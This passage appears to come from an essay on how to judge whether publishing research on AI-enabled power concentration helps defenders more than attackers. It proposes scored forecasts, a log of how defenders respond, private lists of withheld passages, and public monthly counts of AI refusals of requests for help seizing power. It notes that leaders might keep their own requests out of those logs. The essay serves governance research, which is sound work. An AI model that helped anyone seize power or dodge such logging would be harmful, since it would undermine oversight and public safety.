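Authors could start by registering forecasts before they publish. They would record who they expect to read the text, which defenders they expect to respond and by when, and how they think the publication will change each of the three quantities. Nobody will ever score the last of these directly, but the forecasts about defenders can be scored within a year or two. Suppose an author gives a 70% chance that at least one AI company will adopt a proposed rule within a year. The squared error, a common score, is 0.09 if a company does and 0.49 if none does. After twenty or thirty such forecasts, readers could see whether authors habitually expect too much of defenders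 and correct for it.

The forecasts also need a log of responses, in which companies and governments record when they learned of a weakness, whether they knew about it before the publication, what they changed and when, and whether they would have made the change anyway. The log must include publications that led to nothing, or it will overstate how often publications lead to changes. If 12 out of 30 publications led to a specific change within two years, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 23% to 59%. That range is wide, but it would base the bottom row of the table on data instead of guesswork.

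Authors could also keep a private, dated list of the passages they leave out, and check later whether someone else has published the same ideas. If others had independently published 12 of 20 withheld passages within three years, the rate of rediscovery would be about 0.3 per passage per year. This would directly measure how long withholding delays a determined reader, which Commey had to assume. Someone might try to steal such a list, so each author should keep their own and share only the counts.

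Evidence about attackers will remain the scarcest. AI companies could count how often their systems refuse requests for help with seizing power, and publish monthly totals so that researchers could compare refusals before and after a publication. Curious readers, students and journalists would account for most of any increase, and a company's own leaders might be able to keep their requests from being logged. A sudden and lasting rise would still be worth investigating, and it would be visible sooner in these totals than in any dataset of coups.

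The field is small enough for such a system to be practical. As of September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant programme for work on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million. A funder of that size could require authors to register a forecast as a condition of each grant, which would take them perhaps a day.
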